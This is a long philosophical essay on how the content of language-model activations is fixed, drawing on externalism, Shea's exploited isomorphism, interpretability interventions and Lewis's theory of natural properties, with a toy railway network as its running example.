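In a rotated world, those examples also conflict with the training data, where people used "north" to mean north. It seems reasonable to say that the prompt determines the word's meaning for as long as the conversation lasts, just as a word can have a special meaning in a game. The relevant causal history must then include the prompt as well as the training. Another limitation, which Patel and Pavlick acknowledge, is that their grids and colour codes are themselves text. The anchors connected words to other symbols, which were still connected to actual directions and colours through people.

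Patel and Pavlick looked only at what the models wrote. *Context Is King* (2026) examines how a layout in the prompt affects the activations. In one model, distances between the vectors for nine neighbouring keys on a computer keyboard already correlated at 0.53 with distances on the keyboard, and a different layout in the prompt could override this arrangement. When the researchers placed meaningless tokens in a three-by-three grid, distances between the tokens' vectors in another model correlated at 0.43 with distances in the grid, and the grid matched them better than a line did in all six scrambled versions. So a prompt can rearrange the vehicles themselves. The correlation is evidence that the model formed a grid, but it would be the same if the layout were turned or reflected, so it doesn't show which corner the model treated as the top left.

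Anchors can also come from sources other than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's posture and movements. The causal chain from a cup to a camera is much shorter than the one from Lyon to a blog post. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think adding a camera is enough, because a model might still represent nothing beyond patterns of pixels.

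### Which link of the chain

The pixels raise a general difficulty called the distance problem. Lyon, travellers' memories of Lyon, sentences about Lyon and strings of tokens all helped to cause the vector, and the proposal doesn't explain why the vector should represent the city rather than one of the other causes. If the network learns from guidebooks that all misprint station C at kilometre 4, it will put C there too. The network is then wrong if it represents the station itself, but right if it represents what guidebooks print.

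What people write differs from how things are, and not only because of misprints. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) cites a finding by Paik and colleagues that "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", presumably because people rarely mention the usual colour. Language models therefore had trouble predicting the colours of objects. Later models have done better with colour, and researchers report promising results for taste, touch, smell and sound. These improvements suggest that models can learn to correct for what people leave unsaid, which is some evidence that their states depend on bananas and not just on the word "banana".

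Other evidence points the opposite way. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one, although the code worked the same way in both cases. This shows that the likelihood of a text influences the model even when it is irrelevant to the task. The result doesn't show that text is all the model represents, since people also misread unlikely sentences.

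The vector for station C is better seen as representing the nearest cause that many kinds of training text share, rather than the most remote one. Timetables, fares, diaries and photo captions all depend, in different ways, on where C is. C may be at kilometre 3 because a Victorian surveyor found firm ground there, but the vector isn't about the surveyor. If engineers moved C, all of these texts would eventually change, and so would a network trained on the new ones, whatever the surveyor had decided. No single kind of text has this role, because the network could learn C's position from timetables if there were no diaries.

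Someone who thinks the target is text can still answer that it is "timetables or fares or diaries that put C at kilometre 3". This answer is an instance of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. A theory that includes everything that shaped a vehicle in its target cannot count any use of that vehicle as a mistake. Suppose some passengers confuse two stations and write "C" when they are at D. Then D also helped to shape vector 3. On such a theory, vector 3 stands for "C or D", and the network makes no mistake when it produces vector 3 for a message sent from D.

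One remedy is to let only causes during training fix the target, so that later ones can count as mistakes. This handles a typing error in a prompt, but not the confused passengers, whose messages were in the training data. Another is to count only the most frequent cause. This gives C in the example, but frequency is a poor guide if people mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask which information made the state worth keeping during training. They warn that the answer may be "alien", meaning that a model's states may track features of the world for which people have no concept. Perhaps vector 3 stands for something C and D have in common that helps predict what passengers write, rather than for either of them.

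### Targets that cause nothing

Baggio and Murphy think that externalism works for names like "Peano" but for few other expressions. "Democracy" and "mathematics" have histories of use, but in their view those histories lead back to concepts and not to things in the world. They also give the example of a sentence saying that the previous emperor of Kansas has a new mixtape coming out. Readers understand the sentence even though no such emperor ever existed to cause anyone to write anything.

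Structure can help determine what a vector represents even when the thing represented is absent and has caused nothing. Suppose a railway company plans a new station at kilometre 15, newspapers discuss it, and the network forms a vector 3 units beyond the one for E. The station doesn't exist yet, so it has no effects. But if the other vectors have anchors and distance between vectors stands for distance along the track, the new vector stands for a station 3 km beyond E. If the company opens the station at kilometre 16, the vector will be inaccurate. A purely causal account would have to say that the vector is about the plans or the newspaper articles, which would make the vector accurate even after the station opened at kilometre 16. Structure can't help in this way with the emperor of Kansas, who has no position relative to anchored items, though "emperor" and "Kansas" each have a history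 that a longer account could use.

Numbers are a harder case because, on most views, they don't cause anything. A network that learns addition modulo 113 learns from a list of sums that a program printed. Because addition is so symmetric, the complete list fits all 112 interpretations equally well, and only the researcher's decision to call a certain input "5" supports any one of them over the others. Ordinary text provides more causal links, because people use "5" to count passengers and price tickets, and these activities affect what they write. The causal chain then leads back to counting and pricing, but what makes those activities concern the number 5 still needs explaining. That may be easier to explain if Benacerraf is right that being 5 is only a matter of coming after 4 and before 6.

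## How the system uses the structure

Lyon, travellers' reports about Lyon and the tokens in those reports all helped to cause the same vector, so its causes alone don't settle which of them it represents. Its effects may help settle this. A network produces a vector partway through a task, such as answering a question about train times, and later layers use it. If the network succeeds because relations among its vectors match relations in some domain, it exploits the match, which many philosophers take as a reason to say that the vectors represent that domain.

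### Sensitivity and success

Nicholas Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that isomorphisms are too easy to find if any relation among the vehicles counts, and that systems often don't rely on even the clear ones. An isomorphism can therefore help determine content only if the system uses it. Drawing on Shea, Williams splits this requirement into two conditions. Later processing has to be causally sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and the system's success at some task has to depend on how well that relation fits the target.

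Shea uses differences in colour between neurons as an example of a relation that fails the sensitivity condition. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in hue, and these differences happen to mirror differences among things in the person's surroundings. No process in the brain takes the difference in hue between two neurons as input, so it is implausible that the hues represent anything, however good the match.

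The brain may likewise make no use of how its cells are laid out. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so the cells form a rough map. One possible explanation, which Artiga mentions, is that short connections save energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, we could move some cells without changing their connections, and the animal would see just as well. A rat's place cells each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Unlike the cells in the visual map, place cells for nearby spots can lie far apart in the brain, but they tend to activate one another, and before a run they can fire in the order of the route ahead. If rats choose the shortest route by comparing such sequences, they use the pattern of activation, not the cells' positions. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler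 and Doerig (2024) make the similar point for research on consciousness that the neural structure that best matches the structure of experience may not be one the brain can use.

Two networks could contain the same five station vectors but answer questions about journey times in different ways. Trains cover a kilometre a minute. One network measures the distance between the vectors for the two stations and gives that number as its answer. The other looks up a stored answer for each of the ten pairs of stations. To tell the networks apart, an experimenter can move the vector for C one unit further from the vector for A. The network that measures distances then gets all four journeys to or from C wrong by a minute. The other network still gets every journey right, provided it recognises the altered vector as C, so it isn't sensitive to the distances.

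### The rivals under intervention

Moving a vector shows whether a network uses the distances, but not what those distances have to match. Artiga describes a test for this. We have evidence that a system exploits the match between two relations if strengthening the match makes the system more likely to succeed and weakening it makes success less likely.

We can apply this to the network that measures distances. Engineers move station C to kilometre 4, and an experimenter then moves the vector for C to match.

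| | At the start | After C moves | After its vector moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct journey times, out of 10** | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| **Fit with stations, in kilometres** | perfect | imperfect | perfect |
| **Fit with years, in years** | perfect | perfect | imperfect |
| **Fit with A and C swapped, distances copied from the vectors** | perfect | perfect | perfect |
| **Fit with A and C swapped, distances copied from the track** | perfect | imperfect | perfect |

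The years clearly fail the test, because the network recovers just when its fit with them gets worse. Distances copied from the vectors also fail, because a fit that is always perfect can't explain why the network succeeds only some of the time.

Distances copied from the track pass the test, so we also have to look at how the network gets a particular answer right. When a passenger asks about the journey from A to B, the network compares vectors 1 and 2, which are 1 unit apart, and answers "one minute". On the swapped interpretation, these vectors stand for C and B, whose copied distance is 1. But C and B have that copied distance only because A and B are 1 km apart, which is also why the train takes a minute. The explanation needs the real distance between A and B, and station C adds nothing to it. So the copied distances don't explain the network's success as well as the real ones do,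 even though the network's fit to one set rises and falls with its fit to the other.

The same approach works for mirror rivals if the task involves particular stations. Suppose engineers move Q to kilometre 3 on the symmetric line, where P, Q, R and S were at kilometres 0, 2, 5 and 7. When asked how long the journey from P to Q takes, the network compares vectors 1 and 2 and answers "two minutes", which is now wrong. The intended interpretation explains the mistake. On the mirror interpretation, the two vectors stand for S and R, which are still 2 km apart, so the answer should have been right. But if the network's only task is to report the length of the whole line, both interpretations explain its success equally well.

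### Targets that never come apart

Suppose the sleepers under the rails are evenly spaced. The number of sleepers between two stations is then proportional to the distance, and the network has never succeeded without fitting both. The way the network uses the structure can still distinguish the two, because we can ask what would happen if engineers added sleepers between A and B. The train would still take a minute and the network would still be right, so its success is explained by the distance, not the number of sleepers. This test works even if the two targets always vary together in practice, as long as they could vary separately and the difference would matter to the task.

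Williams follows Shea in treating the frog this way. Frogs snap at little black things in the air, and the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, and so food. Snapping at a black speck that was neither would not have helped a frog. This rules out "little black thing" as what the frog represents, but it doesn't decide as clearly between "fly" and "food", since frogs got fed by catching flies.

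Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves in the game Othello to predict legal next moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed in systematic ways. We might say that the network's states represent the position on the board, or that they represent what the moves so far imply about each square. The moves determine the position, so no game could make one description accurate and the other inaccurate, and it is doubtful that they are competing interpretations.

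Othello also allows a rival interpretation. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. A state that represents a corner could therefore represent the opposite corner instead, provided we reinterpret the names of the moves to match. The network's success at predicting legal moves can't rule this out. Players do use each name for a particular square, but that is a fact about players, not about how the network uses its internal board.

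### What counts as success for a language model

A language model's task is hard even to state. In Williams's story, Poland's capital moves to Kraków. A model that then answers "Warsaw" gets the capital wrong but correctly predicts what people write.

Williams uses training to settle which standard applies. On Shea's account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, and nothing corrects it for repeating a falsehood that people usually write. A model with only this training therefore succeeds when it outputs "Warsaw".

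Many models then go through feedback training, in which people compare or rate answers, for instance by how helpful and honest they are. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions guide further training. Williams argues that this process favours true answers because they are true, so a model trained this way can fail when it outputs "Warsaw".

The argument seems right about the difference between the two kinds of training, but it may overstate how much feedback depends on the facts. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw" too. Raters judge by what they believe, so their ratings depend on the facts only as far as their beliefs do. This makes little difference on topics they know well, but on topics they can't check, "what raters accept" may describe the standard better than "what is true". Automatic checks can avoid this particular problem,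 for example by running the code a model has written and rewarding the model if the code works.

A model with only pretraining could still represent the world as a means of predicting text. Williams imagines one that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then work out which mistakes such a person would make. Or it might rely only on which country names and city names tend to occur together. We can't tell which it does just from knowing that its overall task is prediction.

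### Earlier interventions

Much of the early evidence for spatial structure came from probes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia models to predict where places are and when people lived, using data that included 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. For Llama-2, they reported R² values of around 0.9. *World Properties without World Models* later repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which reached 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. It also tested static vectors for the Wikipedia article on each place or person, learned from the article's links and the words around them. These did as well as Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death. Probes of this kind don't show whether later layers use the structure, so they leave both of Shea's conditions open.

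Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose study Williams describes, did intervene. They gave a language model an example pairing France with Paris, then asked it for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to the activation, and its preferred output changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They extracted this vector and added it to activations for other countries. "China" then led to "Beijing", and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers.

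The same step took the model from many countries to their capitals, which is some evidence that the model is sensitive to a relation. But the later layers might respond only to where the activation ends up, without comparing it to where it started. Williams suggests that the model may compute the step from France to Paris and apply it to Poland, but admits that this goes beyond the evidence.

Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this structure contributes to a model's success. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then shifted the activations for a city toward or away from the values the probe associated with its real coordinates. The models had to complete sentences saying which country the city is in. They answered correctly much less often when the activations were shifted away, and only slightly more often when the activations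 were shifted closer, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

Williams has two reservations. Both models had only pretraining, so the researchers should have scored answers by their probability as text, not their truth. And Chen and colleagues changed only the fit with real geography, so they couldn't show that the fit with word statistics mattered less. The task was also undemanding, because a model can name a city's country without knowing where in the country the city is. *World Properties without World Models* found that language models outperform static vectors mostly at such coarse sorting, which richer word associations would be expected to improve.

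### Varying the two fits separately

Williams proposes a better experiment. Researchers would adjust the geometry of a layer, once to bring it closer to the real structure and once to bring it closer to the word statistics, and compare the effects on the model's success. This is possible only where the two structures differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". If the model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals, there should be a layer where moving the geometry closer to that relation improves success more than moving it closer to the word statistics. Success is measured by how probable the output is as text across many contexts if the model has only been pretrained, and by how accurate its answers are if it has had feedback training.

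Recent studies have made the interventions more precise. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each day, they averaged the activations from all questions with that answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model gave to its possible answers. They then compared distances between points on this second curve with two kinds of distance between activations:

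| Task | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Next, they replaced the model's activation with a series of points leading from one answer to another. The most probable answer changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, when the points followed the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days when they followed a straight line. A basic similarity analysis might well measure straight-line distance, so a researcher could find a fairly good match with a relation other than the one most closely connected to the model's behaviour.

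These results are good evidence that position along the curve affects the output. They are weaker evidence that any later layer compares two positions, since a layer that sorted activations into seven regions could also produce the days in order. They also don't test success relevance, because both curves describe the model. If a model had learned to put Thursday before Wednesday, its activations and answers could agree just as well.

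How a network uses a structure doesn't settle whether the structure represents the calendar or text about the calendar. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that word vectors based on which words occur together in Wikipedia arrange the months in a circle. The circle remained after all the data on how often months occur with one another were removed, so the months' relations to other words were enough to produce it.

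In studies of spatial relations, interventions have changed models' answers as well as their probabilities. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified three directions in a model's activations that seemed to correspond to the dimensions of space, and used them to steer its descriptions of where objects were. The steering worked 74.3% of the time across relations such as "above" and "left of", with 100 trials for each relation. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that replacing activations in middle layers reliably shifted answers toward a different spatial path. But the internal features involved overlapped little between different kinds of spatial task, which is evidence against the model using a single map for all of them.

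*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) used photographs, so the models' answers can be checked against something other than text. Changing the part of the activations that encodes an object's position reversed the models' left-or-right answers in a median of 64.6% of cases. If the original answer was right, the reversed answer is wrong. This result comes closer to showing that success depends on a fit with the scene, but it covers only one side of Williams's comparison.

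A model can also represent a structure without making much use of it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models prompts that defined new meanings. Open-weight models often struggled to use these meanings in simple tasks, even when their activations encoded them, and the strongest reasoning models tested were also unreliable. So when a prompt describes a grid of meaningless tokens, the model's activations may match the grid without helping the model answer questions about it.

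None of these experiments improves the fit with the world and the fit with word statistics separately. An experiment that did would also need to specify which word statistics to use. Suppose guidebooks misprint station C at kilometre 4, while timetables, fares and diaries all reflect its real position at kilometre 3. Moving the vector for C to 3 would worsen a model's predictions of guidebooks but improve its predictions of everything else. The real position would therefore be better than the misprinted one even for predicting text. Someone who thinks the target is text could answer that the relevant statistics are those of all the texts together. But for a model with only pretraining, success consists of agreement with all the texts together, so no result could count against this answer. The test can rule out a simple pattern of word use as the target, but not every pattern someone might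 define.

### Whether the structure does any work

If use selects the target, perhaps structure is unnecessary. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, raises this problem for Ruth Millikan, who explains content partly by how a signal's consumers have evolved to respond to it, but also requires an isomorphism between signals and the world. Shea's example is a simplified version of the dance with which honeybees tell one another how far away nectar is:

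| Waggles in the dance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular code** | 300 m | 150 m | 100 m | 75 m | 60 m |
| **Irregular code** | 75 m | 300 m | 60 m | 150 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. But if bees had evolved to fly the distances in the bottom row, and had usually found nectar there, the dances would have meant those distances instead. The bees' responses determine the content, so some isomorphism will exist whatever the code. Shea argues that even with the regular code, the bees respond to each dance on its own and don't exploit the relation between one dance and another. Each dance is useful because it carries information about where the nectar is.

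Shea allows that a system can sometimes use structure. Someone looking for the shortest route through Oxford can measure several routes on a map and choose the shortest. This works because shorter routes on the map correspond to shorter routes in the city, so the person relies on the relations among the points as well as on what each point stands for. Shea suggests that systems can use matches of this kind when they can detect the relation between the vehicles and when the corresponding relation in the world matters to their success.

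The two railway networks differ in the same way. If a new station opens at kilometre 15, the network that measures distances needs only one new vector, 3 units beyond the one for E, to answer questions about all five new journeys. The other network has to store five more answers. The first network's use of the distances determines that they have to fit the track, but their structure explains how it can answer new questions.

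Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, think that even this division of labour gives up the advantage that defenders of structural representation had hoped for. Resemblance was supposed to make content more determinate than it is for a simple detector, such as a cell that fires when a fly passes. But a map of Madison may also fit Waterbury, and it helps visitors find their way around Madison only if they already know which city it is for. Use therefore has to determine what a map represents, just as it does for a detector.

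They also argue that the two differ only in degree. Suppose a scale has a spring that stretches by a centimetre for every gram. A second spring stretches only at every second gram, a third only at every fourth, and so on. Each spring preserves less of the structure of weight than the one before, until the last stretches only once, at 100 kg, and is just a detector for heavy objects. There is no obvious point in the series at which the structural match disappears.

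Gładziejewski and Miłkowski tried to distinguish detectors from structural representations using a thermostat whose metal strip has a different shape at each temperature, but whose shape at 33 degrees is more like its shape at 17 than at 34. The thermostat still works if the designer connects each shape to the right response, so it doesn't need a structural resemblance between the shapes and the temperatures. Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that this overlooks how exploitation helps determine which relations count as a resemblance. Defining shapes as "close" when they have similar effects on the heating might supply such a relation, but it would be copied onto the shapes from their effects, and any working detector would then count as structural.

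The series of springs makes it plausible that there is no sharp boundary between a system that responds to each state separately and one that responds to a relation between states, but experiments can still detect the difference. Artiga gives the example of a cricket with a cell that fires 50 times faster when the cricket hears a bat. If we made the cell fire 100 times faster instead, the relation between its two states would change, but the cricket would escape just as often. By contrast, moving one vector in the network that measures distances makes four answers wrong. Nirshberg and Shapiro seem to be right that structure gives no advantage in determinacy until use has selected a target.

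Philosophers often present structural representation as a clear case of genuine representation, distinct from mere detection. Artiga has doubts about this role and examines five increasingly strict definitions. The weakest requires only that a match explain how the system uses its vehicles successfully, a condition even a cricket's cell can meet. Stricter ones also require the system to use relations between vehicles, to have a component sensitive to those relations, to perform several different operations on the vehicles, and to be able to use them when the target is absent, as a rat does when it plans a route.

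Artiga suspects that the strict cases look like clear representations because of the added conditions, not the structural match. The conditions also don't obviously belong together. For example, an animal's internal clock can keep time for days without daylight but may be only a detector. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that exploited structure marks out a special kind of representation. It matters less for deciding which interpretation of a network is correct, a question Artiga sets aside. The network that measures distances depends on the track and not on the years, whether or not it belongs to the same scientific kind as a rat's cognitive map.

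### Checking several matches against one another

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, think that philosophers have paid too much attention to single matches. In their view, brains typically use several at once. The same activity in the visual cortex may correspond to an object's shape in one processing stream and to its motion in another, and the brain can compare what the streams indicate. A conflict between them is a sign of error that the brain can detect without independent access to the object.

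Suppose the railway network also records how long each journey takes. After engineers move C, these times no longer match the distances between the vectors, and the network could use the mismatch to correct the vector for C. It would then be using the track as the standard for whether its distances are correct, but nothing that happens on the railway could give it a reason to correct a list of years.

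Mamak and Miłkowski make this ability a requirement. They suggest that the cells frogs and toads use to detect bugs may not represent anything, because the animals don't seem to notice a conflict when they swallow a dummy. The requirement seems too strict, since a printed map can be wrong even if none of its users ever find out. But a system that corrects itself provides better evidence about its target than one that only succeeds or fails, because the corrections show which mismatches it treats as errors.

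They also use the idea to answer the philosopher Matej Kohár's objection that the structure of the vehicles is enough to explain success, without any mention of what the vehicles resemble. They reply that resemblance is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on only one of them. The railway network, for example, has exactly the same vectors just before and just after C moves, but it gets ten answers right before the move and six after it, so an explanation of the difference has to mention the track.

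A model trained only on text can compare only matches that come from text. Comparing them can still be useful, since a conflict between guidebooks and timetables may reveal a misprint. If every text contained the same misprint, though, the model would find no conflict to correct. Agreement among several matches also can't rule out a swap that affects all of them. If we exchange A and C in all the distances, journey times and fares, everything that agreed before will still agree. To rule out the swap, something has to connect at least one of the vectors to its own station.

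## Whether some targets are more natural than others

Swapping A and C in every distance, journey time and fare looks contrived. Under a proposal Lewis made in 1984, this is an objective fault in the interpretation. He argued that a correct interpretation must satisfy some constraint on reference, and suggested that this constraint concerns the referents themselves. He credited the idea to the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist but had recommended it to realists.

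### Green, grue and a scattered object

Any collection of things forms a class, however little its members have in common. A few classes reflect real similarities, and Lewis called these more "eligible" to be what a word refers to. He made eligibility a matter of degree, whereas Merrill had treated it as all or nothing. Lewis ranked silver things above metal things, then green things, then grue things, with countless utterly miscellaneous classes far below.

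The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the term "grue". In one version, a thing is grue at a given time if it is green and the time is before, say, 2100, or if it is blue and the time is later. Everything people have correctly called "green" so far was also grue at the time, so their past use of "green" fits both classes, but Lewis's constraint favours green.

A term can still refer to something unnatural if there is good reason for it. "Grue" does mean grue, and Lewis referred to an object consisting of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The correct interpretation best balances making the total theory true against choosing natural referents. Lewis left vague how much weight each should get, and accepted that some indeterminacy would result.

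David Lewis looked to fundamental physics for the most natural properties, such as mass and electric charge. On his view, other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these. The chain for being a cat is long, but the chain for belonging to a random assortment of objects would be far longer.

Robert Williams's *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007) argues that the preference for natural targets follows from a general standard for judging theories, and is not just a device for excluding awkward cases. Suppose we add a law to physics about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the enlarged theory fits every observation as well as the original, but it is worse because it is less simple. To make simplicity objective, Lewis required that theories be written in terms of fundamental properties before we compare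 their length. A theory of what words refer to is also a theory, so the same standard should apply to it.

### What this does to the shuffled rival

On the five-station line, the shuffled rival that exchanges A and C uses a carried-over relation in place of distance. Here are some of its values, for trains that cover a kilometre a minute:

| Journey | Minutes by train | Distance in kilometres | Copied distance |
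|---|---|---|---|
| **B to D** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **D to E** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **B to E** | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **A to B** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **A to D** | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Copied distance is related to real distance much as grue is to green. The two agree over part of their range and then diverge. If d(X, Y) is the length of track between two stations, the copied distance is

d\*(X, Y) = d(s(X), s(Y)),

where s exchanges A and C and leaves the other stations alone. To define d\* we need the whole definition of d and also the definition of s. Both interpretations fit the vectors perfectly, so there is nothing to trade off, and the intended one wins because it is simpler. The same comparison counts against the other 118 shuffled rivals.

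Naturalness also makes it possible for the network to be wrong. Once engineers move C, distances copied from the vectors fit better than distances in kilometres. If fit were all that mattered, we would have to switch to the copied distances and say the network had made no mistake. On Lewis's proposal, we can keep the distances in kilometres if their naturalness outweighs the lost fit.

Williams points out a gap in the argument. The only description we have of the shuffled interpretation is longer, but there might be a shorter one that nobody has noticed. For example, if bus fares between the stations happened to follow the copied distances, "the bus fare from X to Y" would be a short description, at least in English. This gap seems tolerable, since a network with those vectors might then really represent bus fares.

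### Years and mirror images

Lewis's constraint does much less to rule out the years, since physicists use time and length in the same equations. The years may even be more natural than the stations, because defining a railway station requires mentioning passengers and trains, while defining a year takes little more than the Earth's orbit and a convention for counting.

For the symmetric line, the rival mirror-image interpretation uses the same stations and the same distance in kilometres as the intended interpretation. It differs only in which vector it matches with which station, so neither interpretation has more natural referents than the other.

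Williams suggests that naturalness can help with some symmetric cases. In a perfectly symmetrical universe, everyone would have a double on the far side, and "I" might refer to the speaker or to the speaker's double. But "whoever is speaking" is a shorter rule than "the double of whoever is speaking". We could say the same about a network that produces vector 1 when a train is at P, because "the station where the train is" is shorter than "the mirror image of the station where the train is". This relies on the link between trains and vectors, so the anchor contributes more than naturalness to settling what the vector represents. Williams doesn't think the reply works for the complex numbers, where exchanging every a + bi with a − bi preserves all sums and products.

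### The arithmetical interpretation

If short definitions count in favour of a target, pure numbers are a strong candidate. The five vectors fit the numbers 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12, with the difference between two numbers as the relation, and this target has a much shorter definition than a railway. Williams develops a similar worry into a general objection.

The objection uses a theorem Leon Henkin published in 1949, that every consistent theory has a model. To show how to construct such a model, Williams uses a theory that contains only "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We add the name "Fido" for something that is a dog and "Betsy" for something that is not, then let "Fido" refer to 0 and "Betsy" to 1. If "dog" applies to 0 and not to 1, both sentences are true. Because this interpretation is not a shuffled version of the ordinary one, its definition need not contain the ordinary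 definition plus something extra.

If everything that people regard as too obvious to question could be true together in a world with only n things, the construction provides an interpretation on which every word is about the whole numbers below n. We can define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to, so the whole interpretation has a fixed length, however enormous.

The ordinary interpretation has no such limit on the length of its definitions. In a world just like ours down to the level of quarks, but where quarks consist of smaller particles, the definition of "human" in fundamental terms is longer. It is longer still if those particles consist of even smaller ones. With enough levels, the list of numbers is shorter than the definition, and people who behave exactly as we do are talking about numbers whenever they mention one another. Williams calls such worlds "Pythagorean"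 and adds that nobody knows whether ours is one.

Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, replies that the two lengths are not comparable. One counts steps from a basic vocabulary of physics and the other from a basic vocabulary of arithmetic, and nobody knows how to convert between them. Drobňák therefore allows comparisons only between definitions that use the same basic terms. This blocks the conclusion that we are talking about numbers, but it also prevents naturalness from favouring stations over numbers. Drobňák would exclude the numbers earlier, on the ground that language exists mainly to represent the world around us. That is plausible for English but would be an odd assumption about a network that has learned addition modulo 113.

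Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, offers a better reply. O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. If O'Leary had only stated a fact about a mathematical model, the walk would make no sense. This is convincing, but it relies on what people do with a sentence and little on naturalness. The corresponding reply for the railway network is that its journey times are correct because of where the stations are.

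### Doubts about the division

Van Fraassen thinks Lewis's remedy is unnecessary, and he doubts that the division between natural and arbitrary classes has much content beyond the authority of "a venerable philosophical tradition". He traces Lewis's need for this division to an earlier theory of scientific terms. On that theory, a new word such as "hydrogen" names whatever plays the role scientists describe, provided exactly one thing does. If any class can play such a role, many will, so Lewis has to restrict the candidates to natural ones. Van Fraassen replies that people can learn to use and understand a new word without defining it in terms of old ones.

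His own solution covers only the language we speak, so it can't replace Lewis's division when we interpret a network. In defense of the division, Lewis replies that physicists claim to discover which properties are special. If all classes were on a par, it would be hard to say what they had discovered.

We may not need to settle whether any classes are objectively special to reject the shuffled rival. Someone who denies that any are can still say that the length of track explains how long trains take, while the copied distance doesn't. Lewis would probably regard this as the same division as the one between natural and unnatural properties, since he thought that laws of nature are simplest when we state them in terms of natural properties.

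### What Lewis himself believed

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis never held the theory that philosophers took from his 1984 paper. In Lewis's other writings, the conventions of a community determine when people may utter a whole sentence. A grammar then assigns values to individual words, and any values will do if they produce the right results for sentences. Schwarz reads the 1984 paper as a reply to Putnam on Putnam's own terms.

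On this reading, naturalness is useful mainly for interpreting thoughts. When Mary orders mushroom soup, her behaviour fits a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking just as well as it fits a desire for ordinary soup. Naturalness helps to exclude the first desire. It also helps to fix the meaning of sentences too long for anyone to use.

Schwarz also thinks the theory is bad in its own right. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration alone form a much more natural class, so on the theory the word might mean only them without anyone knowing.

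A similar problem could arise for a network. Suppose the railway has a cheap fare zone that contains A, B and D but not C, because of an old boundary dispute. The network charges every fare correctly, using one direction in activation space for the zone. The stations within 7 km of A form a more natural class, which includes C. If the direction represented that class, the network would be wrong about C even though it charges the right fare. Lewis could answer that fit should outweigh naturalness here, but he also needs naturalness to outweigh fit when engineers move C, and a vague trade-off between the two doesn't explain why the cases differ.

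Schwarz repeated the case in *Against magnetism* (2014), and the philosophers Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride have disputed it, partly by citing Lewis's letters. In a reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz concedes that a 1993 footnote is harder to explain away. In it, Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible "to be referents or objects of thought".

Weatherson takes a middle position. He argues that naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable. Because we should interpret people as reasonable where we can, naturalness also affects what they believe, and therefore what their words mean. On this view, "use plus naturalness" is a good rule of thumb for what a word like "green" means, but not a full theory of meaning. If either Schwarz or Weatherson is right, the appeal to naturalness does not transfer directly to activation vectors, because it applies to thinkers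 whose beliefs and desires make sense of their behaviour. A network that answers questions about journey times may have no beliefs or desires.

### Measuring naturalness for a network

The constraint could still be useful if researchers had a way to measure how natural a proposed target is. One candidate is the length of its definition. This presupposes a language, because we can always coin a single word for a complicated property. If d\* is the basic term, real distance needs the longer definition:

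d(X, Y) = d\*(s(X), s(Y)).

Goodman made the same point about colours. Suppose "grue" means green before 2100 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means blue before 2100 and green afterwards. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define green as grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards.

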